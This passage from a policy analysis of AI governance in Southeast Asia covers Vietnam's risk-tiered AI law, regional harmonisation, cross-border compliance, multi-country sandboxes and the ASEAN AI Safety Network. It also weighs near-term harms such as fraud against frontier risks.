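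Finally, the Institute proposes a network of national AI offices that would meet regularly, carry out joint assessments and agree on mutual recognition. Each country would need an office with the power to approve AI systems and accept other countries' approvals. According to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *USABC Policy Brief on AI* (2025), only a few member states had a designated agency for AI, and the rest spread the work across ministries. The Institute's summary doesn't explain how the network would fit with ASEAN's existing working group or with the ASEAN AI Safety Network, which leaders had declared a month earlier. It also doesn't include a role for the five ASEAN members outside the SEA-6.

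### Vietnam's law and its neighbours' plans

Five weeks after the brief appeared, Vietnam passed a binding AI law. Vietnam's National Assembly, in its *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sorts systems into three levels of risk:

- **High:** systems that could do significant damage to life, health, rights, public or national interests, or national security.
- **Medium:** systems that could confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or with content it has made.
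- **Low:** everything else.

The Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in Southeast Asia* (2026) wrongly describes Vietnam's AI law as having four tiers. The law has three, as *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework* from the state news agency's VietnamPlus confirms. The mistake may come from an October 2025 draft, which had a separate class for banned systems, according to Apolat Legal's *Classification of artificial intelligence systems under the Draft Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026). The final law covers forbidden uses, such as exploiting children's vulnerabilities, in a separate article.

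The company that puts a system on the market must classify its risk and notify the science ministry if the risk is medium or high. A high-risk system also needs a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements. A registered or recognised body must carry out the check for systems on a list drawn up by the prime minister. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a legal contact point in Vietnam.

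The law took effect on 1 March 2026, but systems already in use have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance. It is too early to judge how well it works.

Vietnam's risk levels don't correspond to those in the ASEAN AI Guide. Vietnam's medium level depends on whether users could be misled, while the Guide's levels depend on the likelihood and severity of harm. A customer service chatbot that people could mistake for a human is medium-risk in Vietnam, even if it only answers questions about opening hours, but it could be minimal-risk under the Guide because it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A conversion table therefore wouldn't work, and someone would have to assess each system separately under both.

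Other governments are at earlier stages. Malaysia was still drafting an AI Governance Bill in July 2026. Its planned contents include risk categories, incident reports and a sandbox for supervised trials, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act*. SEACEN reports that Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines are also working on strategies, guidelines or draft laws, while Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have barely begun. Singapore relies on voluntary guidance and testing tools such as AI Verify. Vietnam's law encourages mutual recognition of conformity assessments, but Vietnam would have to decide whether a Singaporean test measures what Vietnamese law requires before accepting it.

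The third edition of the Institute's annual report describes this period as a shift from voluntary guidance towards binding rules. The Institute launched the report in Bangkok in March 2026, according to Thailand4's *NXPO and TFGI Launch Regional Report, Shaping Thailand's Frontier Tech Governance Agenda* (2026). The Institute finds that governments now treat AI as critical national infrastructure and are paying for their own supercomputing centres and cloud services. Malaysia's 2026 budget proposed 2 billion ringgit, nearly US$500 million, for a state-backed AI cloud.

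The Institute sees a conflict between this wish for national control and the aim of making systems work together across the region. *Southeast Asia's New Phase of Digital Governance* (2026), the Institute's press release on the third edition, calls the balance between the two the region's "defining challenge". The Institute accepts that governments have legitimate reasons for wanting control but warns that the results may complicate business across borders. It doesn't say which aim should take priority.

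One example of the conflict is Vietnam's law, which requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. The prime minister will issue a list of these applications. Regulators can reconcile different forms and perhaps even different risk levels, but a company can't satisfy this rule with a server in another country.

### A loan application that crosses a border

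On 9 July 2026 the Tech for Good Institute ran a workshop for senior business representatives at a Reuters conference in Singapore. The Institute reported that data sovereignty and security were the participants' top compliance issue, and that compliance was hardest when a company collected customer data in one country and stored it in a data centre in a neighbouring one.

Suppose a lender takes loan applications in Vietnam and sends them to a data centre in Malaysia, where an AI model scores the applicants. Vietnam's AI law covers foreign organisations involved in AI activities in Vietnam, so hosting the model abroad doesn't exempt the lender. The model plausibly counts as high-risk, because a wrong score could lead the lender to refuse someone a loan. If it does, it needs a conformity assessment before use, and a person must be able to intervene in its decisions.

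Vietnamese inspectors can demand technical files, logs and training data. Some of that material is in Malaysia, so Malaysian data protection law may also apply to it. If the model fails badly, the lender must report the failure through Vietnam's online portal. If Malaysia passes its bill as planned, the lender may have to report to a Malaysian authority as well. Vietnam's data localisation rules may also require the lender to keep some of the records in Vietnam.

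The Institute's priorities would ease part of this burden. With a shared definition of an incident, the lender could send the same report to both governments, and with mutual recognition it could have the model assessed once. But neither would settle which regulator may see the data or remove the need to store it in Vietnam.

The Institute's explanation for the fragmented rules in the workshop summary is less convincing. It blames the lack of comprehensive AI laws in most of the SEA-6, which leaves companies under older privacy and security statutes. In the lender's case, however, the new AI law adds duties without removing the old ones, so six AI laws written separately could make the fragmentation worse. The participants' request for alignment across jurisdictions would address the problem better. But they spoke for companies, and the summary proposes little that would help an applicant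 whom the model wrongly turned down.

### How far voluntary guidance can go

Brunei is the best evidence that the ASEAN AI Guide has some influence. It was one of four members without an AI strategy before the Guide, and in 2025 it published a national guide that cites ASEAN's as a key source, according to Fulcrum's *What Is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia*. But Brunei had no existing strategy to replace. ASEAN, which includes Vietnam, endorsed the Guide in 2024, yet the next year Vietnam wrote a law with different categories.

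Most outside observers want something stronger than guidance. SEACEN concludes that voluntary principles "alone will not suffice" without training, coordination between regulators and practical testing. Brookings' *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way* recommends that ASEAN harmonise national approaches to avoid friction between them. The US-ASEAN Business Council, a business lobby, also asks for harmonisation. In GovInsider's *Can ASEAN unify its AI governance?*, the commentator Hamid argues that the regional structures already exist but national governments lack the political will and capacity to use them.

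Hamid's explanation fits the Vietnamese case. ASEAN had already supplied a common vocabulary, but no regional body could have made Vietnam's legislators use it. Malaysia has the next chance to write compatible rules. Its bill is to include risk categories and incident reports, two of the things the Institute wants states to align, and its drafters can consult Vietnam's law as they write. If they define risk differently from Vietnam, companies that operate in both countries will have to classify every system separately under each law.

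## Where AI risk fits in the regional agenda

Vietnam's law and Malaysia's planned bill both sort AI systems by risk, so lawmakers have to decide which harms count. The Institute's publications deal mostly with harms that people in Southeast Asia already face or soon could, such as online deception, AI that performs poorly in local languages, and the loss of skills at work. They contain very little on the most capable models, and guest authors wrote the clearest reference to them.

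### Harms to users, workers and companies

The Tech for Good Institute's 2025 policy brief warned of deepfakes, disinformation and companies that seek out the loosest rules. Such companies would make deepfakes and disinformation harder to prevent.

*Malaysia's role in AI Safety in Southeast Asia* (Yeoh and Tan, 2025) describes deception in more detail. Its guest authors are Bryan Yeoh of the Malaysia Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution (MYCentre4IR), a government-hosted technology policy centre, and Jun-E Tan of the Khazanah Research Institute. They write that scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia have adopted AI to automate fraud and run it on a larger scale. They put worldwide losses at US$18 billion to US$37 billion in 2023, but don't say how much of that is due to AI. They also cite an estimate that criminals have trafficked more than 200,000 people and forced them to carry out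 the scams.

Cyberattacks come up mainly as a threat to stored data. The Tech for Good Institute asked for baseline cybersecurity measures in its 2023 report on DEFA, and business people at its July 2026 workshop worried about exposing data to third parties. Neither the report nor the workshop summary deals with attackers who use AI to break into systems.

In *Enabling Safe and Inclusive Use of AI in Southeast Asia*, Ming Tan notes that developers train many models on web text, over half of it in English, while people in the region speak more than a thousand languages and dialects. Tan warns that existing inequality and bias could carry over into digital services. The article's example of technology suited to the region is GrabMaps, which Grab built with data from drivers and merchants. Conventional maps often leave out alleys that only a motorbike can use, so the example shows the value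 of local data. But GrabMaps is a product of the Institute's founder and has little to do with language.

The evidence on lost skills is thinner. According to the Tech for Good Institute, participants in the July 2026 workshop said that junior doctors could lose the ability to diagnose conditions when hospitals introduce AI imaging too aggressively. This is plausible but anecdotal. The Institute also cites a figure that 43% of employers expect disruption to core skills within five years, but this is only an expectation and covers more than deskilling. The Institute has continued to work on the subject, and ADB lists a policy brief by the Institute on mid-career workers and AI, dated 4 December 2026.

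### Frontier models and loss of control

Concern about frontier models, the most capable models at any given time, centres on the longer-term dangers described in ASEAN's Expanded Guide, such as weapons and loss of human control.

The clearest reference to AI risk in the Institute's publications on regional policy is a sentence in *The Balancing Act*, the July 2026 guest article by Yeoh and Calvin Woo, also of MYCentre4IR. They write that global discussion has moved to the "frontier and existential risks of agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. They want Southeast Asia to be represented in that discussion, but they don't say which of these risks should most concern the region or what its governments should do about them. A disclaimer marks the views as their own, and the Institute does not appear to have taken a position.

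ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, has been blunter but no more specific. In *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*, Kao (2025) said there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". He repeated the sentence in Shanghai eleven months later, but no ASEAN rule puts it into practice.

### What DEFA does about AI

In 2023 the Tech for Good Institute said DEFA's planned AI provision would set up "mechanisms of regulatory cooperation" so that standards and regulations could keep up with new technology. The institute had the rapid spread of generative AI in mind. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, while Facebook took about four and a half years to reach that number.

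Official descriptions have stayed close to this. Kao (2026), in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, said after the negotiations ended that DEFA provides for cooperation in emerging technologies, "with particular focus on AI", and that this sets the stage for regulatory frameworks. If these descriptions match the final text, a government could comply by exchanging information and joining discussions about standards. Any duty for developers to test a model, report an accident or keep a person in charge would have to come from national law.

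DEFA's rules on source code could matter more for safety, because they could stop an inspector from obtaining a foreign company's code when an AI system causes harm. Some trade agreements make an exception for investigations. If DEFA doesn't, it could conflict with inspectors' powers under laws like Vietnam's.

### A trial in several countries at once

The 2023 report also suggests regulatory sandboxes, or supervised trials of new products. It lists a multi-country version among the insights from the ASEAN dialogue it summarises, so the idea may have come from participants. The Tech for Good Institute only outlines how this version would work. Several countries would test the same technology at the same time, share what their regulators learned, and recognise one another's initiatives and policies.

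For an AI tool that reads chest X-rays, a joint trial in Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines might work like this:

1. The company applies to the three health regulators, which agree on the hospitals, the number of patients and the results that would count as failure.
2. Each regulator adapts its rules for the trial and adds safeguards, such as requiring a doctor to confirm every reading.
3. The hospitals use the tool during the same months, and the company reports errors to all three regulators.
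4. The regulators compare results. If errors cluster in one country, the cause may be different equipment or a different mix of patients.
5. Each government decides whether to allow general use, and can rely on the other two trials instead of repeating them.

The comparison in the fourth step is the main advantage over three separate trials. Governments also have more experience to build on than in 2023. According to the third edition of the Tech for Good Institute's governance report, sandboxes are now an established part of regulation in particular sectors.

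Such a trial could still miss rare mistakes and slow harms. If the tool makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 readings, a trial of 2,000 readings has about an 82% chance of never encountering it. Doctors are unlikely to lose their skills within a few months, so regulators would have to follow them for years and test them without the tool. The Tech for Good Institute's *Shaping AI governance in Malaysia* (2026) records that participants at a Kuala Lumpur roundtable in June 2026 raised the same general difficulty, saying that AI failures are often subtle and that harm can emerge slowly.

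Sandboxes are even less able to address deliberate misuse, because they only test products whose operators volunteer them, and scam centres are unlikely to do so. The trial would also cover only one use of one product. If the company later replaced the underlying model, or criminals used the same model for something else, the earlier results would offer little protection.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

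Catching slow or deliberate harm takes people who can test models and track incidents over a long period, and few ASEAN states have enough of them. Many lack the expertise and research facilities to audit a company's proprietary algorithms, according to ISIS Malaysia, a policy institute in Kuala Lumpur. ISIS Malaysia's *As AI use implodes, concerns arise over states' ability to mitigate risks* (2025) proposed a regional network through which states could pool resources and expertise.

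Malaysia made that network a priority of its 2025 ASEAN chairmanship. MyDIGITAL, the Malaysian government agency that hosts MYCentre4IR, reports in *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025) that the region's digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, and that the centre then led a feasibility study and consulted the other governments.

ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Its opening refers to unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). Participation is voluntary and the commitments are non-binding, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* (2025), a summary for civil society groups. The summary mentions the risks of misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical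 capacity.

The Network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research, train officials and help governments develop safeguards. It will support two existing bodies, the meeting of senior digital officials and the AI working group. None of these functions would let it demand access to a model, order a test or stop a release. The leaders left ministers to work out how the Network would operate and who would pay for it.

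In January 2026, Malaysia was to bring ministers a detailed proposal that included a permanent secretariat and a Governing Council of senior officials, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025). Ministers endorsed the declaration at their meeting in Hanoi that month, and Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. His statement, as reported in The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026), doesn't mention funding.

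The formal establishment of the ASEAN AI Safety Network appears to be behind schedule. In August 2025 Kao looked forward to it by early 2026, and in October Gobind gave a similar date for the office, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network*. In July 2026 Woo and Yeoh wrote that Malaysia was still setting up the secretariat, and Kao promised formal establishment "within this year". It appears that none had been announced by early December. Malaysia remained active on the subject, calling in Manila in November for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI governance and safeguards, as reported in The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

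A delay of less than a year is short by ASEAN's standards. The lack of a published budget is more worrying, because a network meant to build technical skill can't do much without paid staff.

### The Malaysian centre's case

The two guest articles are partly advocacy, since MYCentre4IR has led the project from the start. MYCentre4IR also has long-standing contact with the Institute. The head of MyDIGITAL sat on the June 2024 panel that Ming Tan moderated, and Yeoh attended the Kuala Lumpur roundtable.

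Woo and Yeoh's argument about capacity is specific, and it agrees with what ISIS Malaysia had found. In the Tech for Good Institute article, they list several kinds of work in which the region trails the United States, Britain, South Korea and Japan:

- **Red-teaming:** deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.
- **Benchmarking and evaluation:** measuring models against set tests.
- **Alignment research:** finding ways to make AI systems do what people intend.
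- **Threat modelling:** working out who might attack or misuse a system, and how.

The Tech for Good Institute makes a strong case for testing AI models in local languages, though it doesn't quantify how much worse models perform in them. Models built for a global market often handle less widely documented languages badly, which can produce biased or toxic answers and "safety blind spots". For example, a chatbot might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Khmer. A foreign developer with few Khmer-speaking customers has little commercial reason to check for this, while a regional team could write one set of tests and translate it into many languages.

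The centre also hopes for more influence abroad. Gonzalez's *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region* reports that its head, Adrian Marcellus, spoke of gaining a "better voice on the global stage". Yeoh and Tan argue that a bloc of 700 million people would negotiate better with large technology companies and powerful states. That is true only if its governments can agree on what to ask for, and they have so far taken different approaches to AI law.

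### Safety, sovereignty and skilling

The Institute summarises its 2026 findings as three priorities: safety, sovereignty and skilling. They come from six roundtables, one in each SEA-6 country. *Sovereignty, Safety, Skilling*, an article by Detros and programme associate Duong Dinh, examines how the priorities differ between countries. The Institute introduces the article with a call for regional cooperation to make national approaches more resilient and interoperable.

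In its workshop summary, the Tech for Good Institute calls safety "the foundation for AI adoption" and says that governments are moving from rigid mandates towards flexible approaches that focus on outcomes. This is hard to reconcile with the third edition of its governance report, which finds a move towards binding rules.

ASEAN countries understand sovereignty differently. Singapore stresses oversight of how systems operate, while Malaysia is funding a national AI cloud. Thailand has trained a model on more than 100 billion tokens (small units of text) of Thai data. Such a model may serve Thai speakers better, but it still needs safety testing.

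Skilling mostly means teaching people to use AI. Singapore, for example, plans to help 10,000 companies and 100,000 workers over three years. Training people to use AI won't help junior doctors who need practice at diagnosing without it.

Treating safety as a foundation for adoption gives companies a commercial reason to care about it. Ming Tan had made a similar argument in January 2024, writing that governance should "facilitate the trusted adoption of technology" and not constrain innovation. However, a company with a good reputation could win users for an unsafe system. Tan reports that one of the most consistent predictors of trust in digital financial services is whether people think the provider has integrity. Tan accepts that principles are not enough without evidence that companies follow them, but a government that measured success by the number of users might not collect that evidence.

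ASEAN's own plans also lean towards adoption. The Philippines, as chair in 2026, prepared a leaders' declaration on AI-driven growth for small firms. Singapore intends to continue that work in 2027 with shared AI tools and easier use of data across borders, according to Baharudin (2026) in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*.

### Near-term harms or frontier risk first

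Brookings and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit founded in 2024 to make AI adoption safer, set out a broader list of priorities than the Institute's in August 2025. They also drew on six roundtables, held between September 2024 and March 2025. They share the Institute's preference for compatible national approaches over identical rules, and its call for more training and research. Unlike the Institute, they explicitly name the largest risks, advising ASEAN to cooperate on managing catastrophic risk and national governments to address frontier risks alongside practical work such as better data collection.

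The difference may partly reflect who took part. The Institute's July workshop was for senior business representatives, and its Kuala Lumpur roundtable brought together officials, industry and policy researchers. AI Safety Asia exists to reduce AI risk, so it would likely stress that risk. But the two networks overlap. Jun-E Tan contributed to the Brookings report, co-wrote the guest article on Malaysia's role and attended the Kuala Lumpur roundtable.

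Governments in the region have good reasons to start with near-term harms. Fraud has victims now, and local police, banks and regulators can act against it without a foreign developer's permission, while governments there have little say over how the leading laboratories train their models. Some of the skills also carry over, since a team that can test a chatbot for dangerous medical advice in Thai has learned some of what it needs to test whether the chatbot would help someone plan an attack.

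But frontier testing also needs specialists in fields such as biology and hacking, secure ways to handle dangerous findings, and access to models, preferably before release. Programmes to help small firms adopt AI won't supply these. Governments can't put them in place quickly in an emergency either, given that the Network had no confirmed opening almost two years after ministers first endorsed it.

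International rules are also taking shape. Governments held their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. In September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called at the United Nations for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Countries without their own experts will find it hard to judge such proposals and may have to rely on Singapore or on testers outside the region.

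It still makes sense for most ministries to start with near-term harms. The Network is different because most of its members can't afford to do frontier testing separately. Laos and Cambodia are unlikely to build a testing team alone, but eleven states could share a small one in Kuala Lumpur while their own regulators dealt with scams and faulty chatbots.
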